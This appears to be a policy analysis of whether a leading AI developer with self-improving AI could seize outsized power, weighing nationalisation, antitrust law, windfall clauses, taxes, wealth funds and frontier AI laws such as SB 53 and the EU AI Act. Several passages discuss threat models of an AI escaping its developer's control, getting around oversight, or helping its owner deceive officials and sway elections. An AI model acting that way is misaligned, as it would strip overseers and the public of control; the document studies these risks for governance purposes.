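A government could prevent a company from becoming too powerful by nationalizing it. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control.

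By late 2026, the US government owned shares in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes bids for control, unlike the rescues of earlier crises. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. These steps fall short of nationalisation, but they show that officials can put pressure on a developer without waiting for a new law.

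A government takeover of the company would solve one problem but might create a worse one, because a company with superhuman AI still lacks police and an army, while a president who controlled the same AI would have all three. This fits nonplus's view that most of the risk involves heads of government. Automating research also makes a takeover easier, because the government would need the data centres and the weights but not the cooperation of thousands of researchers.

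Under public ownership, a legislature can set up and supervise an independent body so that no one person has control. Courts can also intervene. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he returned them. The case took less than two months, which is very fast for a court. If AI were compressing three years of progress into one, a government that seized an AI developer would gain about six months of progress before a similar ruling, and returning the seized property would not undo that.

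### What earlier leads turned into

The East India Company is a historical example of a business that became a government. It received its charter from Elizabeth I in 1600 and spent most of its first 150 years as a trader. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal, with help from local bankers and a commander who had agreed to change sides. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. By the early nineteenth century the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

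The British East India Company's military lead was temporary. Indian states such as Mysore copied European drill and artillery, and Mysore's army destroyed one of the company's forces in 1780. But by then the company had Bengal's taxes and could keep fighting after a defeat. This supports the claim that a short lead can become permanent if the leader uses it to get something that followers can't copy.

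The East India Company was much weaker in Britain than in India. It needed a government loan in 1772, and Parliament attached conditions to the money the following year. In 1784 Parliament gave ministers authority over the company's political decisions, and in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India, the British state took over its territories. This took 85 years, during which Indians had no vote on who governed them. An AI company, by contrast, would start without an army, and its data centres would mostly be within reach of its own government rather than a voyage of several months away.

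Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil by around 1880 and stayed dominant for three decades. It paid politicians, but it had no army and never came close to ruling the country. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters about its payments to Senator Joseph Foraker, whose career soon ended. The federal government had sued the company in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. By then competitors had cut its share of refining to about two-thirds.

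Standard Oil dominated a vital industry for a generation without gaining political control. But its breakup came 21 years after Congress passed the Sherman Act, which made it possible, and its founder, John D. Rockefeller, grew even richer from his shares in the successor companies. The government could act slowly because refining oil did not help Standard Oil plan its defence, replace its staff or do the work of police. A company with very capable AI might be able to use it for all three, so a government might not have twenty years to act.

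The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this military lead gave it surprisingly little control over other countries. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, fourteen months before it tested its first bomb. The United States had few bombs, and a threat to destroy cities over a blockade was hard to believe. AI could give its owner more influence, because the owner could use it for persuasion, spying or production without killing anyone.

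The American monopoly on nuclear weapons changed the balance of power more clearly inside the United States than abroad. Private companies had been paid to build and run much of the bomb project, but in 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the factories and the nuclear material. By 1948 official policy left the decision to use the bombs to the president alone. If governments come to see self-improving AI as a weapon, this shift of power to the executive may be the closest precedent for what happens to its developer.

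### What would all have to fail

Sceptics point out that a company can't rule a country unless several independent checks fail at once. Rival developers, currently about two or three months behind, would have to stay behind or lose the will to compete. The company's own government would have to let it grow, although officials have already shown they will punish a developer over contract terms. Other states, some with nuclear weapons, would have to accept the result. Voters would have to keep electing politicians who did nothing to stop it, although in 2026 they were moving away from such candidates.

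Suppose, for illustration, that rivals, states and voters each have a 20% chance of failing to stop the company. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. But they probably aren't independent, because an AI capable enough to outcompete every rival would also help its owner deceive officials and influence elections. If the failure of rivals raised the chance of each later failure to 50%, the chance that all three fail would be 5%, about six times as high. The sceptics are right that each added obstacle lowers the risk, but it does so by less than it would if the obstacles were independent.

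Secrecy weakens all the obstacles. Voters can't react to a breakthrough they haven't heard about, and Americans elect a new Congress only every two years, so a six-month lead could begin and end between elections. The obstacles are also much weaker against a head of government who takes over the developer. That person would already command the army, and their government could give orders to rival companies.

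## What competition law and taxation can reach

The sixth premise is that law cannot prevent the first developer from becoming dominant. The United States used a competition law, the Sherman Act, to break up Standard Oil, and the act is still in force. But it forbids only certain ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, and the first developer could avoid most of them.

### What American law forbids

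Section 2 of the Act makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of trade. The Supreme Court defined the offence in a 1966 case against Grinnell, a sprinkler maker that controlled three companies with over 87% of the market for burglar and fire alarms connected to a staffed monitoring station. The judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, sets two conditions. A company must have monopoly power in a particular market, and it must have acquired or kept that power wilfully, not through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell easily met both. It had bought its competitors, and the companies it controlled had divided the country between them and threatened firms that considered entering the business.

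A developer that gained a monopoly because its AI had built a better AI would have a superior product and could charge whatever customers would pay. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004), the U.S. Supreme Court described monopoly prices as lawful and even useful, because the chance to charge them encourages companies to take risks.

Courts also assess monopoly power one market at a time, and they rarely find it in a company with less than half the market. A company that made 30% of a country's steel, cars, software and medicines would be more powerful than any company today, but it might not have a monopoly in the legal sense.

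Merger law is stricter. Section 7 of the Clayton Act (as quoted by FindLaw) bars a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Companies must report large deals in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. This is one of the few parts of competition law in which delay hurts the company more than the government. Merger law could stop the leader from buying a rival AI developer, a chip designer or a large robot manufacturer.

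However, merger law doesn't cover internal growth. In Davidson's scenario, the company acquires about $250 billion of physical capital and then has its robots build the rest. Officials could review some of the first purchases, but not the factories the company builds for itself, because those are not acquisitions.

A company can also get much of a rival's staff and technology without buying the rival. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided this counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was too small a competitor to matter.

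### A secret model, a refusal to sell and a purchase of chips

A first developer could legally keep its best model to itself. In *Trinko*, a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon, which owned the local network, was filling competitors' orders late to keep customers from switching to them. Telecommunications law already required Verizon to share its network. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not separately require this, partly because Verizon had never sold the services at issue to the public and they existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon". A model that runs only on its developer's own computers closely fits that description.

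A developer that already sells access has less freedom to refuse it. The main exception to the right to refuse comes from a dispute between ski companies in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the four mountains and had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it in 1985, because giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to harm a competitor.

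AI companies have made similar decisions. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to its model Claude, saying OpenAI had broken the terms of service. Anthropic had no monopoly, so this raised no serious problem under section 2. A monopolist that cut off a paying rival might have to defend itself in court, but it could argue that the rival was using the access for distillation. Since deciding the Aspen case, the Court has also described it as "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 covers.

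Some lower courts have gone further and required monopolists to share "essential facilities", things that competitors need and can't reasonably duplicate. The world's most advanced AI model might qualify. But the Supreme Court has never accepted this doctrine, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* notes that *Trinko* put the doctrine's survival in doubt.

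The closest precedent for buying up the world's chips favours the buyer. The sawmill company Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the Pacific Northwest when log prices rose and a smaller mill went out of business. A jury found that Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for logs to drive out its competitor, and the court tripled the damages to about $79 million. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict in *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.* (2007). It held that a plaintiff must prove both that the buyer paid so much for its inputs that it sold its own product at a loss, and that it was dangerously likely to recover the loss later by using its power as the main remaining buyer to push input prices down.

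Suppose a developer pays so much for chips that an answer from its AI costs 12 cents to produce, and it sells the answer for 10 cents. That meets the first condition. But a developer that uses the chips for its own research sells no answers, so it has no price to compare with the cost. It also expects to recover its money through better AI, not cheaper chips. The Court listed buying extra supplies as a precaution against future shortages among the legitimate reasons for high bids. A judge could decide that the test doesn't suit this situation, but a plaintiff would need a new legal theory.

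Exclusive contracts would be much riskier for the developer. In the Google search case, a federal court found that Google had kept its monopoly illegally by paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The contracts covered about half of American searches, and rivals couldn't get enough user data to improve. A dominant developer that paid TSMC or the makers of high-speed memory to supply nobody else would be limiting rivals' access to chips in a similar way.

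| What the first developer does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its best model for internal use | Lawful | Lawful unless rivals can't compete without it |
| Never sells to rivals | Lawful | Usually lawful |
| Cuts off rivals it used to supply | Open to challenge in rare cases | Open to challenge if it is dominant |
| Outbids everyone for chips | Lawful in most cases | Uncertain |
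| Pays suppliers not to serve rivals | Open to challenge | Open to challenge |
| Buys a major rival or chip supplier | Officials can sue to block it | Officials can block it |
| Builds its own factories | Lawful | Lawful |

### The European rules

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance itself is lawful, as in the United States, but EU law counts more kinds of conduct as abuse, including charging unfair prices. A developer that had earned its monopoly honestly could still break EU law by exploiting its customers.

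European courts are also somewhat more willing to make a dominant company share. A company usually has to share something it built for its own use only if competitors can't do without it and the refusal would eliminate competition. Closing off something it built for others to use is harder to defend. This distinction mattered in the first major European order about access for AI companies. In October 2025 Meta banned rival AI assistants from the system that businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp, which left only its own assistant. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. A secret model would fall under the first rule, which is more lenient to the developer, because the developer built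 it for its own use.

The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that run very large platforms, so the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion, and runs a listed type of service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not unfairly rank their own products above others, and must let rivals' software work with their operating systems.

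The Digital Markets Act's list of services includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. The Act therefore affects AI mainly where a gatekeeper builds it into one of those services. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses, and which chatbot companies could get Google's search data. These rules could help trailing developers reach customers, but a developer that used its AI only internally would have no users of that AI to count toward the Act's gatekeeper thresholds.

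### How long the cases take

| Case | Begun | First ruling on the main question | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024: Google broke the law | Both sides appealing |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: no monopoly proved | FTC appealing |
| European Commission, Meta (WhatsApp) | December 2025 | None yet | Interim order since June |

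After ruling against Google in 2024, the court took 16 months to decide what Google must do. Judge Amit Mehta issued an opinion in September 2025 and a final judgment in December. Google has to share some search data with competitors, but it kept Chrome, which the government wanted it to sell. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that most of the measures were due to start 180 days after the judgment and last six years.

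Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the measures (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, writing for Google). The government appealed in February because the judge had let Google keep paying for default placement. By 21 October, the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

*United States v. Google* took a little over five years to reach a final judgment, about as long as AI took to get from GPT-3 to the leading models of 2025. Google's lead in search outlasted the case, but a lead of a few months in AI would not have. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) notes that generative AI was barely a factor when the case began. The judgment still covers some of Google's AI products, so that Google can't use the kind of contract it used in search to shut out AI companies that compete with search.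 The Justice Department now argues that the chance for these companies to compete may disappear if Google can keep spending its monopoly profits on default deals.

The case against Meta illustrates a different problem with delay, which is that the market can change before a court rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. By the trial, people were spending much of their time on TikTok. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to show that Meta has monopoly power now (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta’s Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*). He found that Meta competes with both TikTok and YouTube (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*).

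In its appeal, the FTC argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises the filings). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) sides with Meta and points out that the FTC originally allowed the Instagram purchase. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026.

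If the judge's approach stands, it could make a case against the first developer almost impossible to win in time. Suppose the government sues when the developer is six months ahead, and the trial starts four years later. If rivals have caught up by then, the developer has no monopoly and wins. If they haven't, the government can win, but the developer has had four years to use its lead to build factories and gain political influence. A victory for the FTC would help with the first outcome but not the second.

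### Interim orders

The European Commission can issue an interim order before a final ruling if a company appears at first sight to have broken the law and competition is at risk of serious and irreparable harm. It opened its WhatsApp investigation in December 2025, and on 9 June 2026 it gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that Meta said it would appeal. Disobeying the order could cost Meta up to 10% of its yearly revenue.

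This is about a tenth of the time the American cases took, but still as long as the lead Harris had in mind. The Commission also had an unusually easy case. Meta had announced its policy, rivals could complain about it, and the remedy was to restore the previous terms. If a developer kept its model secret, nobody would complain, and there would be no earlier terms to restore.

The Commission also rarely uses this power. The current rules have applied since 2004, and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reports that the order was only the second under them, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019.

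American judges can issue temporary orders too. In October 1997 the Justice Department asked a court to stop Microsoft from making computer manufacturers take its browser along with Windows 95. Two months later the judge ordered Microsoft to stop, though an appeals court overturned the order the following June. Two months is fast enough to matter in a race with a six-month lead. But the judge needs some reason to believe that the company has broken the law, and simply having the best AI doesn't break it. Faster courts would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the main obstacle is what the law forbids.

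### A promise to share extreme profits

If competition law can't stop the first developer from getting rich, another law or contract might make it share the money. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits. They define a windfall as yearly profits above roughly 1% of world output, which no company had come close to earning. The payment works like an income tax with brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

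In their worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion and 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24 billion. The remaining $2.32 trillion is above the 1% threshold, so it owes 20% of that, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. The same brackets give the following results for other companies:

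| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits given away | Share of world output kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 34% | 13.2% |

Under the Windfall Clause, even a company whose profits made up a fifth of world output would keep two-thirds of them. In the RAND example with scarce hardware, only a cut of nearly two-thirds in the leader's reinvestment made its lead fade. The clause would pay for a great deal of public benefit, but because it takes at most half of each extra dollar of profit, it wouldn't stop the leader from pulling further ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the payments to be small enough for signatories to stay competitive, and didn't intend the clause to hold the leader back.

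Relying on profits is a bigger weakness in this scenario. A developer in a race would spend everything it earned on chips and factories, and might report no profit until the race was over. Anthropic, for example, made a loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that companies could hold down their profits with unnecessary investment. They suggest basing payments on market value instead, which companies can't easily lower without upsetting their shareholders. But a company would then have to pay even in years when it made a loss.

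Companies would also have to sign early. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause is compatible with this duty, partly because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs almost nothing. That argument gets weaker as extreme profits become more likely. A company that already expected to dominate the world economy would give up trillions of dollars by signing, and its shareholders might sue.

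### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried something similar in 2019. When it began to take money from investors, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it gave its investors and employees ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions and did not oppose the change.

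The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse if it comes to dominate the economy. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing under the caps, and would now get about $130 billion. If OpenAI paid them $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion, and would now get $2.6 trillion plus whatever the extra shares are worth.

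Sam Altman had told employees in May 2025 that the cap made sense when a single AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong companies. He may be right about the market, since the leading developers are only a few months apart. But the cap would have cost investors money only if one company pulled far ahead, and OpenAI gave up that protection because it thought this had become less likely. A signatory to the Windfall Clause would find it harder to drop its commitment, because it would have a contract with an outside organisation that could sue for the money.

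### Taxes on profits, consumption and chips

A tax doesn't need the company's consent. But the 21% American federal tax on corporate profits, like the Windfall Clause, can miss money that a company reinvests. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment, including chips, in the year they start using it. A developer that earned $100 billion and spent it all on chips could owe little or no federal income tax while doubling its computing power.

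Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the tax problem into two stages. In the first, AI reduces the demand for human work, so governments can no longer rely on taxing wages and should tax what people consume. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and also use a growing share of its resources. Taxing human consumption then raises too little, so governments have to tax the AI systems themselves.

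They compare the second stage to harvesting a growing resource, such as a forest. Cutting more trees now leaves fewer to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income today to income in the future. Suppose an AI company's capital is worth $1 trillion and grows by 30% a year. After ten years it is worth $13.8 trillion. If the government takes 5% of the capital each year and growth falls to 25%, the capital is worth $9.3 trillion after ten years, about a third less, and the government has collected about $1.7 trillion.

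Using taxes to raise money conflicts with using them to limit power. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want governments to distinguish AI that provides services to people from AI that companies use as productive capital. Economists usually advise against taxing investment heavily, because doing so makes everyone poorer later. But in this scenario, the leader gets ahead by investing in chips and robots. To stop it from outgrowing everyone else, a government would need to tax that investment heavily enough to slow growth, which a good revenue tax tries to avoid.

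A tax also depends on what officials can measure. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, is easy to collect when a company bills its customers for them, but would be much harder to collect on internal research, where the only records are the company's own. A tax on computing power would cover internal use as well, and inspectors can check computing power by counting chips and reading electricity meters. However, this tax would also fall on harmless uses, and a company could avoid it by building new data centres abroad, though not within a few weeks.

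Profits are much easier to move between countries. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the US Internal Revenue Service was demanding another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, mostly because of how the company had divided its profits between countries. Microsoft contested the demand. If officials need a decade to work out what an ordinary company owed, they will struggle with one whose AI is better at tax law than anyone they employ. A company that became stronger than expected would owe more tax in principle, but it would also be better at avoiding paying it.

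### Public funds that own shares

A public wealth fund avoids some of these problems because it owns part of the company. In October 2025, Anthropic listed such funds among possible responses to rapid economic change, and in April 2026, OpenAI proposed one that would give every American a stake in growth from AI. Both companies would benefit if voters felt they had something to gain from AI, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

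In 2021, Altman described one way to build a fund. Large companies would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A company couldn't avoid this by spending its profits on chips. Anthropic, worth about $1.75 trillion after its stock market listing, would hand over roughly $44 billion of shares a year even while making a loss. After ten years the fund would own just over a fifth of the company. But if the first developer pulled ahead in six months, the fund would own only 1% or 2% of it by then, so a government would need to get a larger stake beforehand.

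Shares bought or taken early are probably the best of these tools against a company that does better than anyone expected. Their value rises with the company's, and nobody has to calculate its profits or predict which industry it will enter. But they still depend on the company respecting its shareholders. It could refuse to pay dividends for years, issue new shares to dilute the fund's stake, or move its best technology into a separate company that the fund doesn't own. Courts normally prevent the worst of this, but only if they can still enforce their rulings.

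The usual model is Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78% and puts its oil money into a fund now worth about $2 trillion. The fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Oil companies accept the tax because the oil is in Norwegian waters. An AI company can't quickly move its existing data centres, but a rival country might offer it much lower taxes on new ones. A country that doesn't host a leading developer has even less to bargain with. It would get a share of the money only if the company or the company's government chose to give it one.

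### Whether sharing money shares power

A company that gave away half its profits would still decide what its AI does, control its data centres and influence the government departments that relied on it. Owning shares in the company doesn't necessarily give any control either. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but no votes. A public fund that held non-voting shares could make every citizen richer without letting any of them stop the company from misusing its systems.

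Voting shares would give the public some power, but somebody has to cast the votes. If a president appointed the fund's managers, the fund could give the president another way to control the developer. An independent board would be safer, provided the president couldn't dismiss it. Norway's fund keeps its stakes small and doesn't try to run the companies it invests in, so it offers little guidance on how to control one.

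Sharing money could even make the company more powerful. If AI replaced most jobs and a single developer paid for most of the country's pensions and hospitals, politicians would have a strong reason not to break it up or slow it down. Governments funded by oil are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The Windfall Clause carries a further risk, because O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. A company that helped direct $488 billion a year in donations would gain many supporters among the recipients.

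People with no income are easy to control, because a family that has to take whatever the company or the state offers can't afford to strike, sue or support an opposition party. If everyone had a right, enforceable in court, to an automatically paid, fixed share of the gains, they could oppose the company or the government without losing it. The way the money is paid may therefore matter as much as the amount, since a grant that officials or executives can withdraw makes people more obedient.

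## Laws that govern the development of advanced AI

Laws on AI development apply while a company is still training and testing its models, earlier than competition law and taxes, which mostly affect a company that is already rich or dominant. They could make one of the first two premises false by slowing self-improvement or by keeping rivals close behind the leader. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had adopted such laws by December 2026, but the US Congress had not.

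These laws can affect the scenario only if they cover internal deployment. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a developer's most dangerous model might be one it never releases. The developer could lose control of an AI that automates its research, or a few people could use that AI to gain power before anyone outside noticed. Apollo Research recommended that developers decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, and tell selected outsiders, including governments, what it can do.

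### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws and the model for the other two. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

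| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state, usually every three months | Same | Regular risk summaries to the state | Unclear if the model is purely internal |
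| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

All three state laws cover internal deployment, but only lightly. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. New York has the same requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier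 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Illinois, developers send the summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

The officials who receive these summaries can't order a developer to stop. If AI compressed three years of progress into one, nine months' worth of progress would take place between summaries. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to someone else, so a first developer that kept its best model to itself would never have to publish a report on it.

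SB 53 doesn't mention automated AI research or concentration of power, and the other two laws follow its definitions closely. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve an AI helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An AI that helps its owner take over one industry after another does none of these things. A cyberattack that executives closely supervised would also fall outside the definition, although other laws would still forbid it. Falling share prices don't count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count as a catastrophic risk.

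The computing threshold could also miss the most important models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But if a software intelligence explosion made training ten times as efficient, a developer could match a model just above the threshold with a tenth of the computation, and the new model would not legally be a frontier model. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, which is slow compared with the progress in this scenario.

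New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the state cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A $1 million fine would be a minor expense for a leading developer. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

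Enforcement depends on officials finding out about violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), argued that California would have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first. But the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with its duties, which don't include limiting its own power.

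### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that SB 53 makes developers publish their assessments, whereas the EU has them report directly to regulators. The maximum fine is large enough to matter to Anthropic, for which it would be about $2 billion at its current rate of revenue.

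But the Act may not cover a model that stays inside the company. Its duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market, and its preamble excludes purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that does only AI research might meet that description. A regulator could make the new argument that the research is essential to the developer's later products.

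The European documents come closest to describing the scenario. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider, and concentration of power among its examples of risk. Signatories must always assess four other risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but they have more discretion over whether to treat concentration of power as a systemic risk. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but that wouldn't stop a company in California from using it for research.

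### Protection for employees who report a danger

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

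Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report breaches. Illinois has stronger rules on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only reports of catastrophic risk or lawbreaking. Suppose a safety researcher learns that executives are hiding a breakthrough so that they can buy up chips before prices rise. Because this isn't a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would protect her only if she had good reason to think that the company had also broken the law, for example by misleading the state about the model's dangers. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting any employee who reports secret automated research or an attempt to evade government control.

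### Amodei's plan for a waiting period

Federal rules for frontier developers are mostly voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

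The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A provision quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei aims to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding.

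The waiting period would weaken the first premise by slowing the loop. Its effect on the second premise depends on who has to wait. Suppose the leader is 75 days ahead, roughly the gap between OpenAI and its nearest rivals in spring 2026, and the wait also lasts 75 days. The leader finishes a new model on 1 January and can use it for research from 17 March. The follower finishes an equally good model on 17 March. If the follower also has to wait, it can start using its model on 31 May and is still 75 days behind. If only the leader has to wait, both can start on 17 March, and the leader loses its lead.

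A wait that applies to every developer therefore leaves the gap in months unchanged but makes the lead less valuable. When AI compresses three years of progress into one, a lead of two and a half months gives the leader about 4 times the follower's effective compute. If the wait slowed progress to two years of progress per calendar year, the same lead would give the leader only about 2.6 times as much. Similarly, under Gan's formula for a steady gap, the gap in capability shrinks by a third if both developers' own research slows by a third and diffusion continues at the same rate.

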